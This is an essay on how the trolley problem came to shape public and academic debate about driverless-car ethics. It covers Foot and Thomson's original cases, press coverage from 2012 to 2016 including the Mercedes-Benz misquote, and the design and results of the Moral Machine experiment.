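# The trolley problem in public debate about machine ethics: how it spread and what it displaced

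## The trolley problem, machine ethics and the two claims to be tested

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about why it seems permissible to cause one death to prevent five in some cases but not in others. It is named after a story about a runaway trolley (a tram in the British original) whose driver can steer away from five people only by steering into one. During the 2010s, journalists, researchers and teachers began telling a version of this story about driverless cars, meaning vehicles that drive themselves without a human ready to take over. In this version, the car cannot stop and its software must choose who dies. The story became a common introduction to machine ethics, the study of how machines could make moral decisions and which ones they should make.

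Critics claim that the trolley problem took over the discussion of machine ethics, and that people occupied with it neglected more important matters, such as whether self-driving cars can reliably detect what is around them. The first claim could easily be true even if the second is false.

### Foot's tram and Thomson's switch

Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) examines a principle that Catholics invoke in arguing about abortion. The doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to bring about a death one foresees, where it would be wrong to aim at that death as an end or as a means. To see how much the doctrine explains, Foot compared two cases. In the first, a judge can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one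 narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. Both choices would sacrifice one life to save five, yet most people would steer the tram toward the one man and find the judge's plan appalling.

Double effect offers an explanation, because the judge needs the innocent man dead, while the driver would be delighted if the man on the track escaped. Foot preferred a different one. People have negative duties (not to injure others) and positive duties (to help them), and the negative ones are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge, however, would be injuring one man to help others. Foot then looked for a case where the two explanations give different answers. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the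 room of another patient who cannot be moved. Double effect seems to permit this because nobody aims at that patient's death, but it still looks wrong. The distinction between injuring and helping correctly rules it out, since the hospital would be injuring one patient to help five others.

Foot used the tram example to help choose between principles. She acknowledged that in a real tunnel the man might find a foothold and cling on, and wrote that "in real life the certainties postulated by philosophers hardly ever exist". She deliberately set this uncertainty aside, partly because outcomes in medicine are sometimes as good as certain.

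Hallvard Lillehammer recounts in the collection *The Trolley Problem* that the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the problem its name in 1976. The version most people now know comes from her 1985 article in the Yale Law Journal, also called *The Trolley Problem*. In this version, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by standing next to a switch can either throw it and kill one person or leave it alone and let five die. If killing one is worse than letting five die, she must leave the switch alone. Thomson thought she may throw it, which is a problem for Foot's solution.

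The opposite principle, that one may always kill one to save five, also fails. Thomson imagined a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs, and a person on a footbridge who could stop the trolley only by pushing a very large man into its path. Everybody she asked rejected both acts. To test whether the wrong lies in using a person as a mere means, she built another case in which the side track loops back toward the five, so that only the body of the one man keeps the trolley from hitting them. The bystander needs him there just as the surgeon needs the young man, but Thomson still thought it permissible to turn the trolley. She proposed that this is because the bystander takes something that already threatens five people and makes it threaten one instead, by means that do not in themselves violate anyone's rights. Pushing a man off a footbridge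 does violate his rights, even if the trolley then misses him.

None of this gives engineers a rule they could program into a car. Lillehammer notes that in the 1976 paper Thomson warned against applying the distinction between killing and letting die "in any mechanical way" to questions such as euthanasia. In 2008 she changed her mind about the central case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she came to think that the bystander must not turn the trolley onto a stranger, since few of us would turn it onto ourselves. Other philosophers dispute the new verdict too.

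For philosophers, the trolley problem usually comes from comparing two cases with the same death toll and opposite verdicts. Discussions of driverless cars mostly use one case without the comparison, and this difference in usage causes a lot of confusion. In the looser usage, a trolley case is any scenario in which harm is certain and the only choice is who suffers it. The trolley framing is the practice of presenting the ethics of driverless cars, or of AI generally, as mainly a matter of deciding such cases.

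### From the seminar room to surveys and software

Psychologists had already done some of the simplifying. Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen (1993), in *An empirical study of moral intuitions*, gave university students a questionnaire of moral dilemmas to find out which features swayed their answers. Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, ran two brain-scanning experiments, each with nine people, who judged the proposed action in 60 moral and non-moral dilemmas "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Brain areas associated with emotion were more active for dilemmas like the footbridge than for dilemmas like the switch. The researchers called their conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, then put the cases online. Thousands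 of people answered, and the vast majority accepted the switch and rejected the push, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgments and intuitions*. By 2019, a trolley case could serve as a stock item for comparing groups of survey respondents. In *Online panels in social science research*, published that year, each person got one of two versions and chose an answer from 1, "definitely not", to 4, "definitely yes". Respondents reported only whether they would turn the trolley, not whether turning it is permissible and why, which was Thomson's question.

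Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, attributes the habit's rapid spread partly to the 2001 study, which appeared in a major journal and got a huge amount of attention. Other researchers borrowed its method, and soon, he complains, people were using it "just because everyone else is". He does not measure this, but it is a useful warning that an example can dominate a field without anybody deciding that it is the most important one.

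Machine ethics picked up the cases before driverless cars were much in the news. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, traces the idea back to 1996, when the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance. Its makers had to program it either always to put speed first for a dying patient, even if that meant hitting pedestrians, or never to do so. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen were more explicit in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. Writing about driverless trains, they asked, "could trolley cases be one of the first frontiers for artificial morality?" Their reasoning, as Nyholm quotes it, was that such systems make split-second decisions with lives at stake, and that the more complex the traffic, the likelier a dilemma becomes. It was a prediction about how often these situations would come up, so evidence could count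 against it. (The book has no connection with the Moral Machine, the later online experiment that asked millions of people how a car should crash.)

### How a driverless car works

When a self-driving car approaches a parked van with somebody standing beside it, cameras record the scene, radar measures the distance and speed of objects, and lidar uses laser pulses to build a three-dimensional outline. Software then classifies what the sensors have detected, such as a van, a pedestrian, a kerb or a plastic bag. Basl and Behrends stress in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that developers do not write the rules for this step by hand. They train the software on examples and hope that it copes with new scenes.

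Next comes prediction. The pedestrian will probably stay put but might step out, and the software needs a rough probability for each. Planning means comparing the paths and speeds open to the car and choosing one, which here might mean slowing a little and moving half a metre toward the centre line. Finally the car turns the plan into brake pressure and a steering angle, within whatever grip the tyres have on the road. A fraction of a second later there are new sensor readings and the whole loop runs again. (The stages are tidier on paper than in some real cars, where one trained network may do several of these jobs.)

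Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expected developers to model the decisions in this loop as a "partially observed Markov decision process", which is less forbidding than it sounds. At each moment the world is in some state *s*, covering where everyone is and how they are moving. The car cannot observe *s* fully, because its sensors have limited range, objects block the view, and the scene has changed slightly by the time the computer has processed it. So it works with a belief, a probability for each possible state, and revises that belief after every action *a* and every new observation. A policy is a rule that goes from beliefs to actions. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

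R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where R is the reward for taking an action in a state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The engineers choose R. They might give the car some credit for progress, subtract a bit for a jolt and subtract an enormous amount for a collision. Roff notes that exact solutions quickly become too hard to compute, so engineers approximate. Actual cars may use other methods altogether, but any of them has to act on incomplete information, over and over again.

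### Specification, reliability and control

Specification means describing what a system should do so that a system that fits the description gives people what they want. In the formula, this mostly means choosing R. Suppose engineers penalise hard braking heavily because passengers dislike it. The car may then brake too gently when it is only 60% sure that the shape ahead is a person. The error is in R, because the car is doing exactly what R rewards.

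A system is reliable if it does what its designers built it to do, including in conditions they did not foresee. A system can be unreliable even when R is perfect. For example, a car that is meant to stop at stop signs may drive through one because snow has covered half of the sign and the classifier misses it.

Control is people's ability to supervise, correct and stop a system. If a car is creeping toward a fire hose that lies across the road, control means that a firefighter can stop it, the operator can stop it from a distance, and the company can withdraw the faulty software from every other car that night. Even a car that scores well on the other two counts will sometimes need this kind of intervention, because nobody gets everything right in advance.

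A trolley case stipulates that the car has identified everybody correctly and that its brakes and steering will have precisely the stated effect, so reliability is not at issue. Nobody can step in, so control is not at issue either. The only part of the specification left to decide is which person to hit. This slightly complicates the critics' complaint, because deciding whom to hit is itself a specification question. The complaint makes more sense if it means that the trolley problem displaced the rest of specification, including how cautiously to drive when nobody is in immediate danger.

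### Two claims and four tests

Basl and Behrends make the first claim, that the question of how to program cars for accidents, and in particular whether to draw on trolley cases, has dominated both public and academic discussion. They cite several press articles as examples of enthusiasm for the idea, but a few examples don't show how much of the discussion it took up. Roff makes both claims. She writes that scholars and pundits tend to focus on the trolley problem, and that this focus "seems to blind experts and practitioners alike" to other ethical challenges. Her argument is about how the cars make decisions. If she is right, the trolley problem is a bad model of driving, but it doesn't follow that any particular engineer or official overlooked something because of it.

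Three terms distinguish the possible effects. Framing is presenting an issue so that some features stand out and others recede, which might leave a reader thinking that a driverless car is basically a device for choosing victims. Agenda setting is the effect of coverage on which issues people consider important. Crowding out, the strongest of the three, occurs when attention to one issue reduces the attention that another would otherwise have had.

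Four kinds of evidence bear on the two claims. The first is about dominance, the other three about crowding out.

- Share of attention. Take a defined set of texts, sort them by fixed rules and count (researchers call this content analysis). The choice of set matters enormously. Trolley cases could fill most articles on the *ethics* of driverless cars and still be a rounding error among all articles on driverless cars. A passing mention should also count for less than a whole article.
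- Displacement over time. As trolley coverage rose, did coverage of testing, sensor failures or oversight fall, or grow more slowly than it would have otherwise? A comparison helps, say with outlets that never took up the dilemma.
- Changed beliefs. Assign people at random to read about a crash dilemma or about something else, then ask what worries them about these cars. Without random assignment, it is hard to tell whether the dilemma caused the worry or merely attracted people who already had it.
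- Changed decisions. Did legislators, regulators, companies or funders spend time and money on crash dilemmas that they would otherwise have spent elsewhere? People can talk about trolleys for years while the engineers down the corridor carry on working on the brakes.

A large trolley share on the first test would not prove both claims, as some invented figures show. Suppose newspapers print 20 articles on the ethics of driverless cars one year, none of them about trolley cases. Three years later they print 100, of which 70 are about trolley cases. The share of other articles has fallen from 100% to 30%, but their number has risen from 20 to 30. Whether the trolley articles crowded out others depends on how many others newspapers would have printed without them, which the 70% share does not show. If they would have printed 50, then 20 were crowded out. If they would have printed 20, the trolley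 problem brought in ten extra, perhaps because it got editors interested in the subject.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a topic that takes up a small share of public discussion may still do real damage where time is scarce. News websites can nearly always add another article, but an expert committee can't extend its meetings so easily. If it spends four of its ten days on whom a car should hit, it has six left for everything else.

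## How the trolley problem entered press coverage of driverless cars

On 2 June 2012 The Economist asked whether a driverless car should swerve away from pedestrians if this would endanger its own occupants or other vehicles. It also raised questions about a drone firing on a house that might shelter civilians and a rescue robot whose honesty might cause a panic. The passage did not mention a trolley or specify how many people might die. A philosophy blogger quoted it that month in Love of All Wisdom's *On the ethics of robots* (2012) and thought such questions gave people a new reason to study the trolley problem.

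### A school bus and a tree branch

That November, the psychologist Gary Marcus described a driverless-car dilemma in a New Yorker essay called *Moral Machines*. Freethought Blogs' *Can machines be programmed to make moral judgments?* (2012) reproduces the passage, in which your car is crossing a bridge at fifty miles an hour when a school bus carrying forty children gets in its way. The car can swerve, "possibly risking the life of its owner (you)", or keep going and put the children at risk. Marcus wanted to persuade readers that machines will need ethical systems, but he was optimistic about the cars themselves. In an extract from the essay in nicholast's Slashdot post *How Do We Program Moral Machines?*, he predicts that within two or three decades automated driving will be so much safer that it would be immoral to drive yourself, and perhaps illegal.

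Marcus's example is not quite a trolley case, because nobody is certain to die. People who retold it tended to make it more like one by removing some of the uncertainty. In Reasonable Disagreement's *Moral Machines* (2012), written the same month, you expect to die if you swerve, and if you brake you expect to kill many of the children while your airbag protects you. Rough Type's *Moral code* moves the children from the bus to the walkway, where a scuffle pushes three of them in front of the car. On 29 November the Freethought blogger compared the example to "the experiments with runaway trolleys".

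The complaint is almost as old. John Pavlus replied to Marcus in MIT Technology Review, and Experientia's *Morality, the next frontier in human-computer interaction* quotes the heart of it: the real problems would be "practical issues of product and interface design", and designers, lawyers and consumers would settle them. (Three years later the same magazine ran the most famous trolley headline of all.)

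Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, did the most to connect driverless cars with the philosophers' own cases. He wrote an opinion piece for Wired in July 2013, *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier*, and then a longer article for The Atlantic, *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (Lin, 2013). The Atlantic article begins with a small tree branch sticking out into the road. A human driver would drift across the centre line to get round it. An automated car that refuses to cross a double yellow line might stop dead, and the human drivers behind would crash into it. Lin argues that obeying the law is not always the same as driving well. Since there was hardly any law about these cars yet, he saw a chance to write laws that made moral sense before a "public backlash in national news" forced a decision.

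He introduces the trolley problem only after this, and he uses both the switch and footbridge versions to argue that counting deaths isn't enough and that it may matter whether one intends a death or merely foresees it. He adds that the puzzle is harder on programmers than on drivers, because we forgive a driver who makes a bad choice in a split second, but a programmer has months to think about it and so bears more of the responsibility.

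Perhaps half of the article is about issues other than the trolley problem. It might be right to program a city bus to favor its passengers less than a private car favors its owner. Insurers will have trouble pricing the risk, thieves might hijack cars remotely, and other motorists may learn to cut in front of a driverless car because they know it will brake.

Another philosopher, Jason Millar, imagined a car approaching a tunnel with a child in its path, so that it must kill either the child or the driver. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he thought the case had no right answer and concluded that buyers should choose their own "ethics package", much as patients make choices about their treatment. But he ruled out some choices, such as a program that swerves only to avoid males.

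### Asking "who to kill"

Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, reported in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015) that journalists, regulators and academics had asked him "who to kill" more often than any other question in the last months of 2014. An influential working group he belonged to had even briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to fully automated vehicles.

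Smith's account is first-hand, and he was in a position to know. The part about regulators and the working group is more worrying than the part about journalists, because regulators and group members have little time to spare. But Smith didn't publish a tally, if he kept one. In early 2012 he had used a version of the thought experiment to argue that engineers shouldn't assume there is always one right choice, so people thinking about the dilemma had a reason to raise it with him. He doesn't name the working group, and "briefly" suggests that its members reconsidered. His account doesn't show what else they would have discussed.

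Smith asked instead how safe is safe enough. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year. Automated vehicles might eventually reduce that number, but getting there will involve mistakes and some deaths, so somebody has to balance caution against urgency. He thought crash dilemmas had some relevance but that people had "overhyped" them compared with this question.

The headlines that people usually blame for the obsession came after Smith wrote in January 2015. In June the technology site Techdirt ran *Should Your Self-Driving Car Be Programmed To Kill You If It Means Saving A Dozen Other Lives?* (2015), which warned that Google and its rivals had not yet had this debate, at least in public. In October two psychologists and a computer scientist, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, posted the preprint *Autonomous Vehicles Need Experimental Ethics* (2015). They argued that manufacturers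 and regulators would soon need psychologists to find out which crash rules the public would accept, and offered three small surveys as a demonstration. In the subtitle they asked whether we are ready for "utilitarian cars", meaning cars that minimise the number of deaths.

Nine days later, MIT Technology Review covered the surveys in *Why Self-Driving Cars Must Be Programmed to Kill* (2015). In its example, a car can't stop in time to avoid ten people crossing the road, but it can steer into a wall and kill its owner. Under the headline, the magazine wrote that carmakers "must solve an impossible ethical dilemma" before self-driving cars can become widespread. The article itself summarizes the surveys fairly carefully and explains the researchers' concern that if people refuse to buy cars that might sacrifice them, they will keep driving ordinary cars, which kill more people.

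The magazine article left out a sentence in which Bonnefon and colleagues conceded that such situations "may be exceedingly rare" but predicted that their emotional pull would still bring them "broad public exposure" and disproportionate weight in decisions about the cars. The researchers saw this as a reason to study them. The article gave the situations that exposure without telling readers how rare they might be.

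The preprint described "multiple public discussions" of these crashes as easy to trace, but reported finding no scientific article on the choices a car must make in them. It cited Marcus's essay for the claim that the decision is a moral one. At least in this field, then, researchers took the topic from public discussion, and magazines later covered it again with the researchers' data. At the time, the legal site Lawfare connected the Technology Review article to both Marcus and the old trolley hypotheticals.

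### Mercedes-Benz answers the question

In the autumn of 2016, Mercedes-Benz appeared to answer the trolley problem. At the Paris motor show, the reporter Michael Taylor interviewed Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at the company. In *Save the driver, says Benz*, published on an Australian car site on 5 October, Taylor (2016) wrote that the company would program its autonomous cars to save the people inside and had "unequivocally answered" the paradox.

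Von Hugo did say "Save the one in the car", but in none of the quotations does he claim that passengers matter more. He reasoned that if the car sacrifices itself for people outside, nobody can tell what happens to them next in a complicated crash, "so you save the ones you know you can save". He expected the question to become less relevant over time, and said that 99 per cent of the engineering work went into keeping cars out of such situations.

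He also said that Mercedes had put more than 1,000 people through a driving simulator to find out whether they understood how to switch the automation on and off, and whether they suffered from "mode confusion", which is not knowing what the car is doing. That is a problem of control, the kind of issue that critics accuse the trolley problem of displacing. Taylor put the tests at the end of his article. *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016), which Fortune published ten days later, does not mention them. This is only one interview, and Fortune might never have run a story about simulator tests, but it is rare to be able to compare what a reporter had with what other outlets used.

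Car and Driver published the interview on 7 October, according to Motor Authority's *Mercedes denies claims its self-driving cars will prioritize own occupants*. In the interview's scenario, quoted in Jalopnik's *Mercedes Decides Who An Autonomous Car Should Save*, children run into the road, with a speeding truck on one side and a cliff on the other. The headlines then got worse. Brown, in *Mercedes's Self-Driving Cars Will Kill Pedestrians Over Drivers*, treated the matter as confirmed. Business Insider's *Why Mercedes' decision to let its self-driving cars kill pedestrians* (2016) did take the company's side, but only called the decision probably right. The Register (2016) cited von Hugo's phrase "You could sacrifice the car" to accuse him of valuing a car above a human being, although the car in his example has people in it.

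Mercedes then said that von Hugo had been misquoted and that some of his words were missing. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians, That Would Be Illegal* printed the full statement from Daimler, the parent company. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems "are entitled to weigh the value of human ...". It said that German law does not allow deciding in favour of one person and against another, and that it had never decided in favour of occupants. It added that its engineers were working on avoiding dilemmas, for example by having the cars drive in a way that avoids risk.

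It's hard to say whether the reporter got it wrong. Jalopnik contacted Car and Driver, which had not heard from Mercedes about any error. Two outlets carried nearly identical quotations, but this is weak corroboration because WGBH's *Carmakers question the future of the automobile, the driver and the industry* (2016) names Michael Taylor as Car and Driver's reporter too. Most likely, a manager reasoned aloud about a hypothetical and the press reported his reasoning as a product specification. That would fit both the quotations and the denial of any such policy.

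The correction did not spread well. Fortune added it to the bottom of its article on 20 October but left the headline unchanged. On 21 October, a Dutch university blog post, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Self-driving Mercedes will be programmed to sacrifice pedestrians to save its passenger(s)* (2016), still warned buyers that they would be making "a certain moral choice". A Mercedes spokesman in Australia said that if somebody jumps in front of a car, technology can do nothing "except reduce speed of impact". His remark was about braking distance, but MediaPost's *Mercedes-Benz Says Driverless Car Would Save Passenger Over Pedestrian* used it to support the claim that the cars would hit a child to save the people inside.

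Jalopnik convincingly explains why carmakers hate being asked whether a driverless car should save its occupants or pedestrians. Saving the occupants would mean that rich people's Mercedes run over everyone else, while saving the pedestrians would mean that nobody buys the car. Reporters can get a good headline from either answer, or from a refusal to answer.

### Obama, Ito and Templeton's protest

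While the Mercedes story was circulating, Barack Obama discussed whom a self-driving car should hit when every option would harm someone. He had agreed to guest-edit an issue of Wired, and chose to talk about artificial intelligence with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. Their conversation, published online on 12 October 2016, also covered cybersecurity, jobs, diversity in technology and Star Trek, according to MIT News. Ito's laboratory had recently launched an online exercise that asked the public to choose whom the car should hit in such crashes.

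Brad Templeton, who writes and lectures about what he calls robocars, was appalled by the President's remarks. In *Yikes - even Barack Obama wants to solve robocar "Trolley Problems" now* (2016), he says that his friend Ito had prompted them. He also says he is asked about the dilemma at almost every talk he gives. Two nights earlier, he had watched another speaker get it as the second question of the evening. The speaker looked at his watch and said he had won a bet with himself about how soon it would come up.

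Templeton has several technical reasons for thinking that the cars will hardly ever face such a choice, but his protest at Obama is mostly about what happens when powerful people take a rare problem seriously. Once a government has suggested that companies should solve the problem, a company that ignores the suggestion has to fear being asked after a crash why it didn't solve it. So it will spend time on the programming, legal review and paperwork.

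Templeton argues that even a short delay would do far more harm than good. Suppose human drivers would kill 12,000 people a year on some set of roads, driverless cars would kill half as many, and one death in 1,000 involves a real choice of victim. Holding the cars back for a month to work on crash ethics would cause 500 more deaths. If the cars were released without that work, 500 people would still die that month, but on average fewer than one of those deaths would involve a choice that a better program might have made differently. He would therefore leave trolley cases to "car 2.0".

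Templeton's argument depends on two premises. The first is that these choices are that rare, which he suspects but admits nobody had measured. The second is that working on them would delay the cars. He plausibly explains how that could happen but gives no example of a company where it had. His post is good evidence of how often audiences asked the question, but his claim that the question would do harm is a prediction.

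### Why this question and not another

The documents show the order of events and, in most cases, what each writer wanted, but why so many people repeated the question has to be inferred.

One explanation is that writers already knew the trolley problem. Simon Beard, who works on the ethics of AI, points out in *The problem with the trolley problem* that almost every introductory ethics course includes it. Lin and Fortune's reporter, at least, knew it, since both retell the classic version. This familiarity probably mattered more in later coverage, when writers took from the problem a name for their examples and a stock of variations. It can't explain how the subject started in the press, because neither The Economist's question nor the passage about the bus mentions a trolley.

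Beard also suggests that the puzzle is already "about a vehicle killing people", so an ethical car would seem to need an answer to it. This is plausible, but hard to separate from the first explanation. *The Trolley Problem and the Moral Machine* (ArtEZ Press, 2024) offers a slightly deeper explanation, that people imagine a driverless car as a human driver replaced by a machine that makes ethical decisions and can justify them. If they do, they will naturally ask about the car what they would ask about a driver, and are less likely to ask about a network of sensors, maps and remote operators. Lin raised this concern in 2013, quoting Peter W. Singer of the Brookings Institution, who thought we were still at the "horseless carriage" stage, describing the technology by what it lacks.

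The trolley problem also drew attention partly because anyone can answer it. People who know no engineering can have an opinion about whether a car should hit ten pedestrians or swerve into a wall, but few people have one about how a classifier should treat a half-hidden stop sign. The Slashdot post about Marcus's essay drew 604 comments, though that number means little without comment counts for other posts. Templeton's experience with audiences is better evidence, since they could have asked him about anything. He attributes their interest to morbid attraction, heightened by the idea of a machine deciding who lives.

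A fourth possibility is that reporters had little else to write about. The scenarios are all set in the future, and Smith stressed in 2015 that cars able to replace human drivers reliably did not yet exist. Without a fleet, there were no crash statistics to report or victims to interview, but reporters could always write about hypothetical victims. This was surely part of the reason in 2012, but the explanation is weaker for October 2016. By then, drivers had died using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that still depends on the human, and Templeton mentions three agencies investigating. Reporters had real deaths to cover and still wrote about hypothetical ones. If a shortage of material was the main cause, the dilemma's share of coverage should have fallen as driverless cars began to have accidents.

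The last explanation is the supply of experts. Philosophers and psychologists had spent decades refining these cases, and the driverless car industry seemed to need them. Bonnefon and colleagues offered their expertise in their abstract, and Lin wrote that philosophers' long experience with ethics could be applied to robot cars. The research did contribute to the coverage, since Taylor and Fortune's reporter both mentioned the team's later paper in Science in their Mercedes stories. But by the researchers' own account the public discussion came first, so the supply of experts can better explain why the topic lasted and grew than how it began.

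The best guess is that the possibility of machines killing people raised an ethical question, the trolley problem offered a familiar way to pose it, and researchers then kept producing new results for reporters to write up. The dates fit this sequence, but they would fit equally well if editors had just copied one another, as Kahane thinks psychologists did with the trolley method.

### Lin's defence

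In the Atlantic article, Lin anticipated the objection that a driverless car would almost never face a trolley case. He wrote that anyone who complains about the odds is "missing the point", because programmers must tell the car what to do in every situation they can foresee and give it principles for the rest. He argued that they will therefore have to confront the decision even if no human driver ever does.

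This is half right, because the car will do something in such a crash whatever the programmers write. But a company can tell the car how to act without ranking an adult against a child. Smith's alternative was to give it a few general rules, such as slow down, avoid humans, avoid obstacles and stay in the lane, and to accept that these will sometimes produce a bad result. Lin could reply that ignoring age is also a moral choice that the company should be able to defend. That seems fair, though it leaves much less to debate than the newspaper coverage suggested.

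His other defence is that he was trying to start a discussion. In a book chapter, *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, he tells readers that he will "mainly raise the questions" and does not presume to have definitive answers so early on. His record supports this, since besides the tree branch and the insurers, he has worried about cars that drive past certain shops because an advertiser paid for it, the car as "big brother on wheels", and a shortage of organs for transplant once fewer people die on the roads. *Philosophers are building ethical algorithms to help control self-driving cars*, a press article that lists these concerns, calls him one of the few philosophers looking at the subject "outside the Trolley Problem".

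Interviewers still tended to open with a trolley-style dilemma. When Lin went on the radio to talk about *The Ethics Behind Driverless Cars*, the host began by asking listeners to picture ten pedestrians walking into the road, too close for the car to brake. Smith, though irritated, didn't blame people like Lin. The idea that choosing victims is a paramount challenge for these vehicles was, he wrote, "probably not the intent of the thoughtful proponents of this thought experiment".

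## The Moral Machine and the crowdsourcing of crash decisions

The research that made headlines in 2015 was based on three small surveys. By the time Bonnefon and colleagues published it in Science on 23 June 2016, as *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, it had grown to six surveys with 1,928 participants. The same day, Rahwan's group at MIT opened the Moral Machine, a website where anybody could decide whom a driverless car should kill, and millions of people did. By the autumn of 2017, some of the group had helped to build a program from the answers that could make these decisions itself.

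### Cars for other people

The participants were Americans who do small online jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and they earned 25 cents each. In one survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another survey, the number of pedestrians ranged from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it saved one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved. People liked the idea less when they imagined a relative in the car with them, though their average rating stayed above the middle of the scale.

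The researchers then asked people how likely they were to buy the cars, on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protects its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a relative to save more people. A separate group divided 100 points among several crash programs, judging them as moral choices, as programs for other people's cars and as programs to buy. A program that killed its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 as a purchase.

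Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, meaning that everybody does best if all cooperate but each person is tempted not to. Suppose one of eleven people will be the passenger and the other ten will be pedestrians, but none of them knows which they will be. If the car minimises deaths, each has a 10 in 11 chance of surviving. If it protects its passenger, each has a 1 in 11 chance. So all eleven should want a car that minimises deaths. But a buyer already knows they will be the passenger, so they are tempted to choose a car that protects them.

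Participants didn't want the usual remedy, a law that makes everybody cooperate. Average agreement with legally enforcing such sacrifices was below the midpoint in every scenario, and the median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without the regulation to 21 with it. The researchers therefore warned that a law meant to save lives in these crashes could cause more deaths than it prevented, because people would put off switching to safer cars. Templeton made a similar argument about delay, but he blamed cautious companies instead of reluctant buyers.

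These figures probably exaggerate the reluctance. Nobody could buy such a car in 2015, and participants, unlike ordinary car buyers, answered just after imagining it killing them. Bonnefon and colleagues say that the gap reflects public feeling at the start of a new issue and may not last. The preference for owning the protective car is more convincing than the size of the gap, since it appeared under differently worded questions. Bonnefon (2017), in *Voitures autonomes par quoi serez-vous choqués*, a piece for the newspaper Libération, added that buyers can be too sensitive to how a car divides risk between them and other people. That seems right, since a car that makes fatal crashes ten times rarer could be a good buy even if it would sacrifice its owner in some of those that remain.

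### A survey built to spread

Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza built the website. As Awad and Dsouza recall in *Inside the Moral Machine*, the idea came up about six months before the launch, when Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan were sitting in a bakery near MIT discussing a follow-up to their surveys. Awad and Dsouza tried out designs for a month and chose one modelled on personality quizzes and "engineered to encourage sharing". They still expected it to be a mere companion to the Science paper. It crashed half an hour after it opened. The two of them had a flight to Chicago that day, and ended up repairing the site in the taxi from the airport and in the hotel lobby. (Rahwan's project page, *Moral Machine*, recommends Bonnefon's 2021 book *The Car That Knew Too Much* for the full story.)

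The biggest wave of visitors came in early October 2016, when the site reached the front page of Reddit twice. YouTube celebrities filmed themselves playing it. Awad and Dsouza made sharing buttons for particular languages, and the site became very popular on Japanese Twitter and the Russian network VK.

The trolley problem spread in the press partly because anyone could answer it. The Moral Machine website made answering even easier and gave people a result to show their friends. Awad and Dsouza say they can't tell how much the site increased interest in driverless cars and how much that interest brought people to the site.

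### Thirteen crashes

A session consists of 13 crashes. In each one, a driverless car's brakes have suddenly failed, and the user sees two pictures, one of the car staying on course and one of it swerving, and clicks on the preferred outcome. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the Nature paper that reported the results, gives an example in which the car kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal if it stays on course, or the man, woman and boy inside it if it swerves. At the end, the site shows which character the user spared most, which one they killed most and how their priorities compare with everyone else's.

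The victims came from a set of twenty characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session had two crashes for each of six contrasts: humans against pets, more people against fewer, young against old, fit against "large", women against men, and high against low social status. The thirteenth crash was completely random. In every crash the software also varied three other attributes, for a total of nine: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

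In the supplement, Awad and colleagues calculate that there were about 26 million possible crashes, excluding the random ones. Of these, 82% are just different ways of making one group bigger than the other. For age there were 461 combinations of characters, with 18 variations on each, and the car always had the same brake failure.

The strength of the design is that it randomised enough to test nine attributes at once, which an ordinary survey could hardly do. Young characters were no more likely than old ones to be crossing legally or riding in the car, so if users spared the young more often, it was because of their age.

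To keep the experiment manageable, the researchers made every crash a trolley case. Users had no option to ignore the differences between the groups. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later examined this omission in a retest. Some users were confused, and one asked on Reddit why the car couldn't just stop.

The site had a "Classic" mode, drawn in sepia, with the switch, the footbridge and Thomson's loop. Users could compare the cases there as philosophers do, but the Nature paper does not discuss their answers.

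### What 0.49 means

The Nature paper draws on 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. For each attribute, the researchers calculated how much it changed a group's chance of being spared. For age, this is

P(spared if young) − P(spared if old)

Exactly one group survives in each pairing, so the reported difference of 0.49 between young and old means that users spared the young in about 745 of every 1,000 pairings and the old in about 255 (0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49). A difference of 0 would mean an even split, and 1 would mean that users spared the young every time. The difference for staying on course was only 0.06, so users let the car carry on in about 53% of cases and made it swerve in about 47%.

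Users most strongly favoured humans over pets, then larger groups over smaller ones, then the young over the old. Weaker preferences followed, in descending order, for people crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit, women, and pedestrians over passengers. The researchers measured status only by comparing executives with homeless people. When single characters were compared with an ordinary adult, a girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher and a cat's was 0.16 lower. Criminals ranked below dogs and above cats.

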